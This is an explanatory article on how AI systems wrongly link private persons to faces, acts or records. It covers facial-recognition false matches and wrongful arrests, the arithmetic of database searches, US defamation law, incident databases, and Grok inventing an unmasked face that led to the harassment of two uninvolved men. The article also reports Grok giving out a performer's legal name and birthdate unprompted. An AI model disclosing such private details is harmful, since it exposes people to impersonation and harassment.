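# AI misidentification of private persons and accountability for the harassment that follows

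## What counts as misidentification and who is involved

Misidentification by an artificial intelligence (AI) system occurs when the system links a real person to a face, an act, a text or a record that is not theirs. Facial recognition software, chatbots and the AI-written summaries above search results can all make this error. Many of the people affected are private persons, who hold no public office and have not sought attention. Some have lost customers, received threats from strangers or been arrested. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit, after facial recognition software wrongly identified her. Woodruff sued the city. *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),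 describes the case.

### Kinds of misidentification

Woodruff's case is an example of a face matched to the wrong person. Facial recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, computed so that photographs of the same person give more similar lists than photographs of different people. A search compares the list for an unknown face with every list in a database and returns the closest. If the right person is not in the database, the closest entry belongs to somebody else. The operator can set a threshold, a similarity score below which the software returns nothing, but a stranger who looks enough like the suspect will still score above it.

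Some misidentifications begin with an invented face. An image generator asked to remove the mask from a picture of a man cannot recover his real face, so it draws a plausible one. In January 2026, after an immigration officer fatally shot a woman in Minneapolis, users of the platform X asked Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies publicly to posts there, to "unmask" the officer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334*, an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, Grok reportedly produced a fabricated face, which spread widely together with a false name. At least two uninvolved men reportedly suffered harassment. The entry attributes the face to Grok but leaves the origin of the name open. The name caused much of the harm, because without it people would not have known whom to contact.

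A system can also name the right person but state false facts about them. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Because the same process produces both true and false sentences, a model can write a fluent account of a conviction that a real, correctly named person never had. Engineers call such a false statement a hallucination. Many chatbots add retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or posts and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, but it can also supply false posts. One common result is namesake merging, in which the system combines facts about two people with the same or similar names into one description, though every fact may be true of someone.

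The remaining kind of misidentification attaches the wrong name to a real act or text. After the mass shooting at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok misidentified key people in the attack, according to OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack*. With texts, a quotation or message is credited to someone who never wrote it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a nonfiction book that reportedly contained AI-generated and misattributed quotations.

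These errors call for different remedies. A stricter threshold might have prevented Woodruff's misidentification, but it would not have helped in Minneapolis, where there was no real face to compare.

Exposing a person's true details is a separate wrong, usually called doxxing. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok reportedly gave out an adult performer's legal name and birthdate without being asked. The performer had worked to keep both private, and impersonation accounts reportedly followed. A correction could not help, because the details were true. The database's automated classification puts that case under privacy and the Minneapolis case under false or misleading information. One victim can suffer both wrongs, because once a crowd has the wrong name, somebody usually goes looking for that person's real address.

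### From an output to a threat

In a hypothetical case, a driver knocks down a cyclist on a town's main street and drives off. A passer-by's video is genuine, but it shows the driver's face for only about a second and is too blurred to identify anyone.

A local man posts a still from the video on a social platform and publicly asks the platform's chatbot who the driver is. The chatbot's retrieval software fetches recent posts about the crash, one of which contains a stranger's guess. The language model turns the guess into a plain statement that the driver is a woman who runs a nearby bakery, but she was at work when the crash happened.

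Three parties have acted so far. The developer trained the model and shaped how it responds when someone asks it to name a person in a picture. The operator, which runs the chatbot as a service, chose which posts the chatbot could draw on and whether it would answer such questions. The user asked a question that could not be answered from the video, which is forgivable.

He then copies the answer into a new post and adds a photograph of the bakery, which is harder to forgive because he is now making the accusation himself. An account with a large following reposts it with the word "confirmed," and thousands of others pass it on, most of them without having watched the video. The platform's ranking system shows the post to people who follow none of these accounts. By evening the baker is getting calls at home, and one message mentions her daughter's school. The people who send these messages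 are harassers, even if they sincerely believe the accusation.

Institutions also become involved. A hotel that buys bread from the bakery cancels its order. The police receive forty tips naming the baker and send an officer to question her. All forty tips trace back to a single chatbot answer, which was based on one guess, although they look like reports from forty separate witnesses.

Two days later, the police find the actual driver through a repair garage and announce it. The man deletes his post. When asked again, the chatbot names nobody. Screenshots of its first answer still circulate, and the hotel has signed with another supplier.

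Some real cases involve fewer parties. When police search for a face and arrest whoever the software returns, they act on the name directly, without a post or a crowd. The roles can also overlap, since one company may develop the model, run the chatbot and own the platform. The labels are unsettled too, as two entries in the AI Incident Database show. The Minneapolis entry lists the users who asked for the unmasked face as Grok's "deployers", while the entry on the performer's legal name lists xAI and X. Both choices are defensible, but they suggest holding different parties responsible.

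Causation is also hard to establish. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that blaming an AI system for a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, and that this often cannot be known. The baker's case has this problem because the guess was online before the chatbot repeated it. Some people would have believed it anyway, but it is unclear how many, and a company defending itself would surely argue that it was most of them.

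### Private persons and public figures

In the United States, the legal position of someone like the baker depends heavily on whether she counts as a private person or a public figure. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. A magazine falsely implied that he had a criminal record and cast him as part of a political plot. He sued for defamation, which means telling others something false that damages a person's reputation. The magazine argued that Gertz had to prove actual malice, meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Public officials and public figures must prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

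The Court refused to extend that burden to private persons. Each state may set an easier standard for them, as long as it requires some fault. One reason was that private people seldom get the hearing that officials and celebrities usually get when they deny a false story, although the Court conceded that rebuttal rarely undoes the harm for anyone and that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie." The Court gave more weight to a second reason, that public figures have generally accepted the risk of scrutiny by seeking office or influence and private people have not. But a private plaintiff who does not prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money.

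Some people are public figures for all purposes because of their general fame or power. More often, a person becomes one for a limited range of issues by stepping into a particular controversy to influence its outcome. Being talked about does not meet that test. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979), a book had falsely listed Ilya Wolston as a Soviet agent. He had ignored a grand jury subpoena in 1958, and fifteen newspaper stories mentioned the episode. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he remained a private person, "dragged unwillingly into the controversy."

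In another 1979 case, *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, the U.S. Supreme Court added that defamation defendants cannot create their own defense by making the plaintiff a public figure. This rule especially protects people who have been misidentified. The baker does not become a public figure because a false accusation against her gets a million views, and under the Court's reasoning she should not become one by merely denying it.

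Giving interviews carries more risk. The Digital Media Law Project's *Georgia Defamation Law* describes the suit of Richard Jewell, the security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and was wrongly suspected of planting it. A Georgia appeals court treated Jewell as a limited-purpose public figure because he had given a series of interviews in which he tried to influence how the public saw security at the park. A wrongly accused person who goes on television to talk about chatbots in general, and not only about their own innocence, could face a similar argument.

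### What incident records can show

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the press, and two large records collect it. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and human editors, and it covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. An entry records that someone reported a harm but does not certify that the report was right. The OECD monitor is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and that language models pick out events that caused harm or plausibly could and write the summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

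By mid-November 2026 the entry numbers of the AI Incident Database had reached 1828, while the OECD's monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. The tenfold gap mostly reflects how each one counts. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. This distorts the record of misidentification cases, because the correction and the lawsuit nearly always come after those four days.

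Individual editors shape the AI Incident Database just as much. On its contributor list, the editor Daniel Atherton has 902 new incidents and the next named person has 93. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton warns that clusters among them do not measure how often harms occurred. Many came from Kosovo because he had searched the local press there. Two others, one from 2021 and one from 2024, concern reported wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, and a count by date of entry would place both in 2026.

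One entry may also cover more than one victim. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot with even a small chance of hallucinating can affect thousands of people, and the database groups closely similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported. The facts of an entry may also remain disputed. OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) summarizes the case of LaDonna Crutchfield, whom police wrongly arrested over a shooting. Crutchfield alleges in her lawsuit that a facial recognition match led to the arrest, but the police have disputed that AI was involved. Companies seldom help settle such questions. The database's editors began collecting official responses from developers and deployers, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 of its incidents, found very few.

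That study used the records to trace how police, companies, courts and the press respond once a harm becomes public. The records are well suited to this, and they can also establish that a kind of error happens outside the laboratory and recurs with the same product. They cannot give an error rate, which is the number of wrong identifications divided by the number of searches or answers. News reports provide an incomplete count of wrong identifications and no count of searches or answers. Estimating the rate requires running a system on cases with known answers and counting the failures.

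## How face recognition matches the wrong person

Face recognition software does two jobs. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face. When a detective wants to identify someone in a security camera image, the software searches a whole database, which engineers call a one-to-many search. This kind of search gives strangers far more chances to match, and it led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff.

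### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search begins with the probe, a photograph of the unknown person. The software finds the face, adjusts its size and angle, and computes a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. It then compares this template with every entry in the database and ranks the entries by similarity score.

The search results depend on how the operator has set up the system. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a slide deck from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition, describes the options. With a threshold, the software returns only the faces that score at or above it, which may be none. This suits automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where staff seldom check the result. Police have traditionally searched without a threshold. The software then returns a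 fixed number of faces, perhaps fifty, however low their scores, and an analyst or detective decides whether any of them shows the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, the correct decision is to reject all of them.

Two error rates matter most. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system accepts as the same person at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate because fewer strangers score high enough, but it raises the miss rate because some true matches no longer do. Only better software or a better photograph can lower both. The scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale.

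### The arithmetic of a large database

Suppose a database holds 10 million faces and the false match rate is one in a million. Each search makes 10 million comparisons, so on average about 10 strangers will score above the threshold. Suppose also that the right person has a 50 percent chance of being in the database, and that the system finds them 95 percent of the time when they are.

Over 1,000 searches, the right person is in the database 500 times, and the system finds him 475 times. The same searches also return about 10,000 strangers, so about 4.5 percent of the returned candidates are the right person.

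The same numbers give the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one stranger. NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* notes that such a search avoids an error only if every comparison falls below the threshold. If F is the false match rate and N the number of faces in the database, the chance of at least one wrong candidate is 1 − (1 − F)^N, which here is above 99.99 percent.

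Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false match rate to one in 100 million, and the system then finds 90 percent of the people it should find. The 1,000 searches return about 450 right candidates and 100 wrong ones, so a returned candidate is right about 82 percent of the time. The system also misses 25 more suspects than it did at the lower threshold. A detective may reasonably prefer the lower threshold, since a missed suspect may never turn up again, while an investigation can in principle rule out a wrong match.

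Ranking by score improves the odds because the right person usually comes first when he is in the database and the photograph is good. An investigator who looks only at the top face at the original threshold would be right in about 475 of the 1,000 searches. Ranking cannot help in the 500 searches where the suspect is absent, because the top face belongs to whichever of 10 million strangers the software finds most similar to him. A larger database is more likely to contain the suspect, but it also contains closer lookalikes.

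The top score can sometimes distinguish a true match from a lookalike, since a true match between two good photographs usually scores far higher. The score is less helpful when the photographs are poor. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a NIST report on one-to-many search (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), found that for at least 5 percent of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

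The example also makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the software compares the probe separately with every entry in the database. Most products do this, but a significant minority do not. Some of those use a search index, and with some of these the number of wrong matches barely grows with the size of the database. The second assumption is that every pair of strangers has the same chance of a false match, which NIST's measurements contradict.

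### What NIST's tests have found

The best software is very accurate when it has a good photograph. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother described adding his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when he searched with a 2021 driver's license photograph, a picture in shadow or even a full profile. Nearly all of them failed on a few other pictures. Grother concluded that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate, with caveats that include twins. A test on one man's photographs cannot establish an error rate, but these conditions describe where the software works. Stills from shop security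 cameras often don't meet the quality condition.

NIST's large tests supply error rates. In the July 2024 results, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a wrong face. After NIST's August 2025 report, the American developer ROC announced its miss rate for matching travelers' photographs against 1.6 million faces, which Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gives as just below 0.001 percent. That figure is probably a slip for a proportion of 0.001, or one in 1,000, because the best algorithm in a similar 2023 test missed 0.09 percent. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced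 that it had placed first in every mugshot test, including one with 12 million people, and had made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in matching visa and border photographs, but it gave no absolute rates.

The kind of photograph can matter more than the choice among leading vendors. The table gives the miss rate of the best algorithm in each test, taken from Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results from March 2023.

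| Type of photograph | Faces in database | Missed, with a threshold | Missed, right face not ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshot | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Webcam | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Immigration kiosk | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Profile | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |

At the threshold in the third column, 0.3 percent of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a wrong face. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen, so it photographs people looking down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and it cuts off part of some faces. Of these tests, the kiosk test is the closest to a ceiling camera in a shop. The best software missed nearly 50 times as many people in the kiosk photos as in mugshots, with a database of the same size. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 24 percent of the people in the kiosk photos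 at that threshold. The software has improved since 2023, but the tests still use photos of travelers and arrested people, who mostly know that a camera is in front of them.

Bad photographs cause face recognition to miss true matches, but it is less settled whether they also cause false ones. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on images that are too clean. NIST responds that false matches between strangers occur even with excellent portraits, and that poor quality may raise or lower the rate depending on the algorithm. Grother did show, however, that two images of different people can receive a high similarity score when one is tiny, in this case 32 by 24 pixels.

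Differences between demographic groups are much larger for false matches than for misses. With one algorithm and one fixed threshold, NIST found a false match rate of about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The cause is partly training. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an algorithm trained on too few faces from a group can give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group. This can happen even in well-lit photos, though poor lighting does add to misses, for example by underexposing dark skin.

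In one-to-many searches, the make-up of the database also affects how many people are wrongly matched. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which comparisons between two different women produce a false match once in 100,000 times and comparisons between two different men once in 10 million. Among people who are not in the database, about 200 of every 1,000 women searched would get a wrong match, compared with 8 of every 1,000 men, even though the database holds four times as many men.

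The difference in false match rates between demographic groups varies widely by product. In NIST's one-to-many test, one algorithm wrongly matched West African women at about four times the rate for East European women, and another at about 60 times the rate, after allowing for how many women from each region were in the database. A police force cannot infer the size of this difference from its vendor's high accuracy ranking. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate, which causes some extra missed matches in every other group.

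### Why a second look often fails

Human reviewers can catch obvious mismatches, such as a suspect of the wrong age and build, but the software has already removed them. It lists the people who look most like the probe image, so the errors left for reviewers are harder to catch.

Suppose that the reviewers in the earlier example see only the top face and judge it wrongly 30 percent of the time, whether or not it is the right person. Lawyers for one wrongly arrested man cite roughly that average error rate for professional examiners on simulated tasks. The reviewers would accept about 330 of the 475 right candidates and about 160 of the 525 wrong ones, so roughly a third of the people who passed review would be innocent of the crime.

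Police often try to confirm a face recognition match by showing a witness a photo lineup, in which the suspect's picture appears among pictures of other people, known as fillers. *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida filed for Robert Dillon, explains why the witness's choice adds very little to the search result. The software picked the suspect because he resembles the person on the video. Officers then pick fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers usually look less like the person on the video than the suspect does. A witness who is looking for the closest likeness will therefore choose the suspect whether he is guilty or not.

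Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida, was falsely accused of a crime at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. He says he had never been to the town. According to the complaint, police had a grainy image run through a state face search system, which returned his photograph in a list of possible matches. A witness who had not seen the crime then picked him from a lineup. The officer allegedly left out of the warrant application that the suspect was supposed to be a regular customer and that a search of license plate readers had not placed Dillon's vehicles in the area. After his arrest in August 2024, Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped the case, but Dillon told Good Morning America that clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year. No court has ruled on his allegations.

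### Wrongful arrests

Robert Williams's wrongful arrest was the first such case to become widely known in the United States. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for a theft from a watch shop and held him for about thirty hours. Face recognition software had matched his driver's license photograph to a poor still from the shop's video, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a lineup.

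In June 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and accepted new rules for its police. They may no longer arrest someone on a face search result alone, or put that person in a lineup without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The city also agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which detectives used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The lineup rule is the important one, because lineups had made mistaken matches look confirmed. In 2023, before the rule was adopted, the same department arrested Woodruff after a face search and a lineup.

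The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026) counts Dillon among 15 people in the United States whom police are known to have wrongly arrested because of a false match. The complaint names most of the others. Eight of the arrests it lists were public by the end of 2025, and five more became public in the first half of 2026. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a lineup.

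The 15 cases are a minimum, because arrests can take years to come to light. Police in St. Louis arrested one man on the list in August 2021, and the press reported it in January 2025. Another arrest, from June 2021, became public only in April 2026. Someone whose charges are dropped may never learn that a face search started the case. The rise in reported cases may therefore come as much from lawyers and reporters asking whether police used a face search as from police making more mistakes.

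Many of the victims lived far from the crime. Police arrested Randal Quran Reid in Georgia on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Angela Lipps was at home in Tennessee in July 2025, babysitting four children, when US marshals arrested her at gunpoint for police in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent about six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), and sued the city and a detective for $10 million that September. Such distant matches happen because the databases are so large. Florida's system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, and a lookalike found among so many people could easily live far from the crime. When a match lives hundreds of miles away, investigators need some evidence of travel before they ask for a warrant.

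### Wrong matches in shops

Shops use one-to-many search differently, comparing the face of everyone who walks in with a watchlist of suspected thieves. Almost none of those people are on the list, so nearly every search should return nothing. Suppose a chain scans 100,000 shoppers a day against 10,000 listed faces, with a false match rate of one in 10 million. It will get about 100 false alerts a day. If 20 listed people also come in and the system recognizes 19, about five in six alerts will be for innocent customers.

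The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to check customers against a watchlist until 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced an order barring the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and NIST uses the case as its example of false positives in operation. Staff acting on the alerts followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had loaded the watchlist with poor images and had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The order held Rite Aid, as the operator, responsible for those choices.

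British cases show that shoppers can also be wrongly accused when the software has worked. In 2024 a woman told the BBC anonymously that staff at a Home Bargains store had called her a thief, searched her bag and made her leave. Facewatch, which supplies the system and its shared watchlist, later admitted the error to her. In Manchester in 2025, staff at two stores made Danielle Horan leave. The software had recognized her correctly, but someone had put her on the watchlist over toilet rolls she had paid for. In early 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in London told Warren Rajah to leave after a face recognition alert. The company apologized and said that the alert had been for someone else and that staff had approached the wrong person. A lower false match rate would not have helped Horan or Rajah. They needed someone to check the watchlist entry, or look at the picture again, before speaking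 to them.

### Published photographs and public search engines

Publishing the wrong person's photograph can harm them even without an arrest. After the Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka in 2019, the police posted the names and photographs of six suspects. One of the photographs showed Amara Majeed, an American student at Brown University, beside another woman's name. Majeed quickly denied the accusation, and Arab News reported a police statement confirming that the person pictured was not wanted for questioning. The police apologized (Fox News, *Sri Lanka police apologize for misidentifying American woman as suspect*, 2019). Majeed has said that she received death threats.

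No one has confirmed that face recognition caused the error in her case, although writers on AI often cite it as a failure of the technology. An officer who picked the wrong picture by hand would have produced the same post. The case is poor evidence about software, but it does show what happens to a private person when an authority publishes the wrong face.

Members of the public can now run one-to-many searches too. Sites such as PimEyes and Lenso.ai take a photograph of a face and return similar faces from the web, with links to the pages where they appear. Even if the site gives no name, a linked staff directory or local news story often will. False matches are more likely than in police searches because the web holds billions of pictures. In a collection of three billion faces, even a false match rate of one in a billion would return about three strangers per search. A person trying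 to identify someone in a viral video also has no lineup rules to follow, no supervisor and usually no other evidence that could rule out a candidate.

### Whether treating a match as a lead is enough

Police say that face searches produce suspects in cases that would otherwise stall. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, of which 1,851 produced a possible match and 998 led to an arrest. Analysts therefore returned no match for about three quarters of the requests, which is consistent with effective review. London's Metropolitan Police, which scans crowds against a watchlist, reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. With a small watchlist and a high match threshold, false alerts can be very rare overall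 but still unevenly distributed by race.

The NIST rankings that vendors cite measure how often the software finds a person who is in the database and how often it returns a stranger at a set threshold. They do not measure what a detective does with a ranked list that has no threshold.

The volume of searches also supports the police. Florida's system alone handles more than 8,000 a month, while the ACLU counts 15 wrongful arrests nationwide over several years. Even if the true number is many times higher, most searches do not end in a wrongful arrest, but that is partly because most do not end in any arrest. The useful figure would be the share of arrests following a match that are wrong, which cannot be calculated from the known cases.

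Most police forces and vendors respond to concerns about errors with a rule that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach adopted that rule in 2022, two years before Dillon's arrest, in a written order that calls the results "strictly investigative leads". According to the ACLU of Florida, the order listed no steps that officers had to take next. A lineup seemed to satisfy it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy but still wrongly arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

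The rule fails in such cases because it defines what a match is not but does not specify what else officers need. Detroit and Indiana go further and prohibit arrests based only on a match followed by a lineup. On the facts alleged, this would have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests. It may also let a guilty person go free, since in some crimes a victim's identification is the only other evidence. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition altogether and accept that risk in every case.

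ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. Meredith held that the Constitution bars police from arresting someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached trial. Meredith found good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Requiring that explanation would add little work for the police, and it would let the judge reviewing the warrant application ask what else connects the suspect to the crime.

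## How chatbots invent faces and misname people in photographs

A police face search starts from a picture of the person the police want. After the Minneapolis shooting of January 2026, however, people on X and Facebook looked for the officer using a partly invented picture, in which Grok had drawn the half of his face that his mask covered. Chatbots also put wrong names to genuine photographs, usually without comparing any faces.

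### Why software cannot see under a mask

Engineers call filling in a missing part of a picture inpainting. Many of the programs that do it are diffusion models, and Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are*, set out the usual method. During training, the software adds random noise to a real picture, x_0, in many small steps. After step t the picture has become

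x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and a_t shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0, so that by the last step hardly anything of the picture is left. A neural network learns to estimate ε from x_t. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network estimates. For inpainting, the network also receives the visible part of the picture and a map of the gap, and it learns to produce fillings that fit their surroundings.

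When a chatbot fills in the hidden lower half of a face, the mouth and jaw it invents depend on the visible eyes and forehead, the user's request, the training pictures and the random noise the image starts from. The real mouth and jaw affect the result only through what the eyes and forehead reveal about them.

The eyes and forehead suggest age and sex, so the software seldom gives a young man an old man's chin. But thousands of men could have nearly the same eyes and brow with different jaws. The software draws one of those jaws, and a second run with new random noise draws another. Other kinds of image generators have the same limit, because the picture they receive does not contain the missing information.

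Other photographs of the same person can supply the missing details of a face. Ding and colleagues observe that earlier methods tend to fill large gaps with generic features, and their own software preserves a person's identity better by working from five reference photographs. That could help repair a damaged family portrait, but it cannot help identify a masked stranger, because choosing the reference photographs requires already knowing who he is.

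### How far the invented faces are from the real ones

*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) tested commercial chatbots on this task after the Minneapolis case. ChatGPT and Gemini each completed 400 portraits that had the lower half removed, and Grok completed 80. Face recognition software then scored how similar each completed face was to the original, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

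Those averages may overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because the top half of each completed face came from the same photograph used for comparison, with the same pose and lighting. But a real mask shows some of the shape beneath it, while a photograph with the lower face cut away does not. So Cooper and Farid also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The averages were 0.41 and 0.37, about halfway between the scores for a stranger and for the right person.

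The next table shows how often the software failed to match an unmasked senator to the portrait at three thresholds. The last column is a calculation for a database of 10 million faces.

| False match rate | Same person missed, two real photographs | Same person missed, unmasked picture | Strangers expected in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0% | 8.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 1,000 |
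| 1 in 1 million | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 10 |

The second column is based on only 100 pairs of photographs, so its tiny figures must be estimates from a fitted curve, but the gap between the second and third columns is too large for that to matter. At the threshold where the miss rate is only 8.1 percent, the right senator would be somewhere among 100,000 strangers. The last column also assumes that invented faces match strangers as often as real ones do. Cooper and Farid did not measure how often invented faces match strangers, although this is the error that harms bystanders. If invented features are generic, they may well match more people.

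Repeated runs produced different faces for the same person. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the results scored between 0.29 and 0.54. The averages they reported imply a one-in-a-million threshold of about 0.42, so roughly half of those pictures would have matched the senator. Gemini's 100 pictures scored between 0.21 and 0.36, and none would have matched.

Senators are also an easy case because their portraits may have been among the models' training images, while a private person's face probably was not. Cooper and Farid allow that later models may do somewhat better, but they attribute the difficulty to the problem itself rather than to the limits of the software. A better generator will draw more convincing skin and teeth without making the picture more accurate.

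### The Steve Grove case

On January 7, 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car in Minneapolis. Goldin (2026), in *FACT FOCUS*, a fact check for the Associated Press, found that bystanders' footage never shows the officer without his mask. X users uploaded stills from the video and asked Grok to remove the mask, and Grok produced pictures of a man with a complete face.

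The pictures differed from one another. In one version the man points with one hand, in another he is smiling, and in a third he has both hands on his phone, according to Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*. Duke (2026) reported in *Fact Check* that one person who posted a version said Grok had made it. Others presented the face as a photograph and asked whether anyone had seen the man. Some of the images drew more than a million views in a single post. When a Gizmodo reporter asked Gemini about one of them, it replied that the image was probably a real photograph (*Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*, 2026), so a skeptical user who checked with a chatbot could have ended up believing the image was real.

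The name "Steve Grove" was circulating with the face by that night. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found a January 7 Facebook post in which the poster paired the two and told readers to demand Grove's prosecution. The false accusation affected two men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke on Thursday to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE and never went by "Steve." He and his family received threats. After many complaints about him, Meta removed his personal account and then quickly rejected his appeal.

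The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, relays Grove's account of thousands of hostile posts, including one that urged people to find his address. Some people accused the newspaper of hiding the truth and called for a boycott.

The newspaper identified the officer as Jonathan Ross on January 8 without needing to see his face. Officials had mentioned that a car had dragged him in an earlier incident, and the details matched a federal court filing that named Ross.

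The origin of the wrong name is less clear. Cooper and Farid write that the unmasked image led to it. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher, more specifically, that people ran the invented face through a reverse image search that returned the name. Tuquero notes that the Missouri man resembles the generated face, as this theory would predict. But Thompson found the origin unclear, and so did Brumfiel (2026), in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Gizmodo mentions another possibility, that the rumor began with the name of the well-known local publisher. In that case, people looking for a "Steve Grove" online would have found several and picked the one who looked most like the picture. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence for the reverse-search theory, especially since there were several pictures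 he could have resembled. Nobody has published the search result that would settle the matter.

Even so, the name and the image contributed to the harassment in partly separate ways. Strangers used the name to work out whom to contact. The image probably added little to the publisher's ordeal, because his name and city were enough to make him a target. It did more harm to the gun shop owner, because it gave people a reason to believe that a man 500 miles away, with a slightly different first name, was the officer. It also made an unsupported rumor look as though it was based on a photograph.

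People also misidentified Good and the officer that week without AI. Goldin's fact check describes people sharing pictures of the wrestling broadcaster Renee Paquette as if she were Good. Paquette replied, "Wrong Renée." Others used a photograph of a woman who had appeared in the same university announcement as Good, and some shared an image of a man with a Nazi tattoo as if he were the officer. Crowds already attach names to whatever pictures are available, and Grok added to the problem by generating a picture where none existed.

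### Sharpened pictures of suspects

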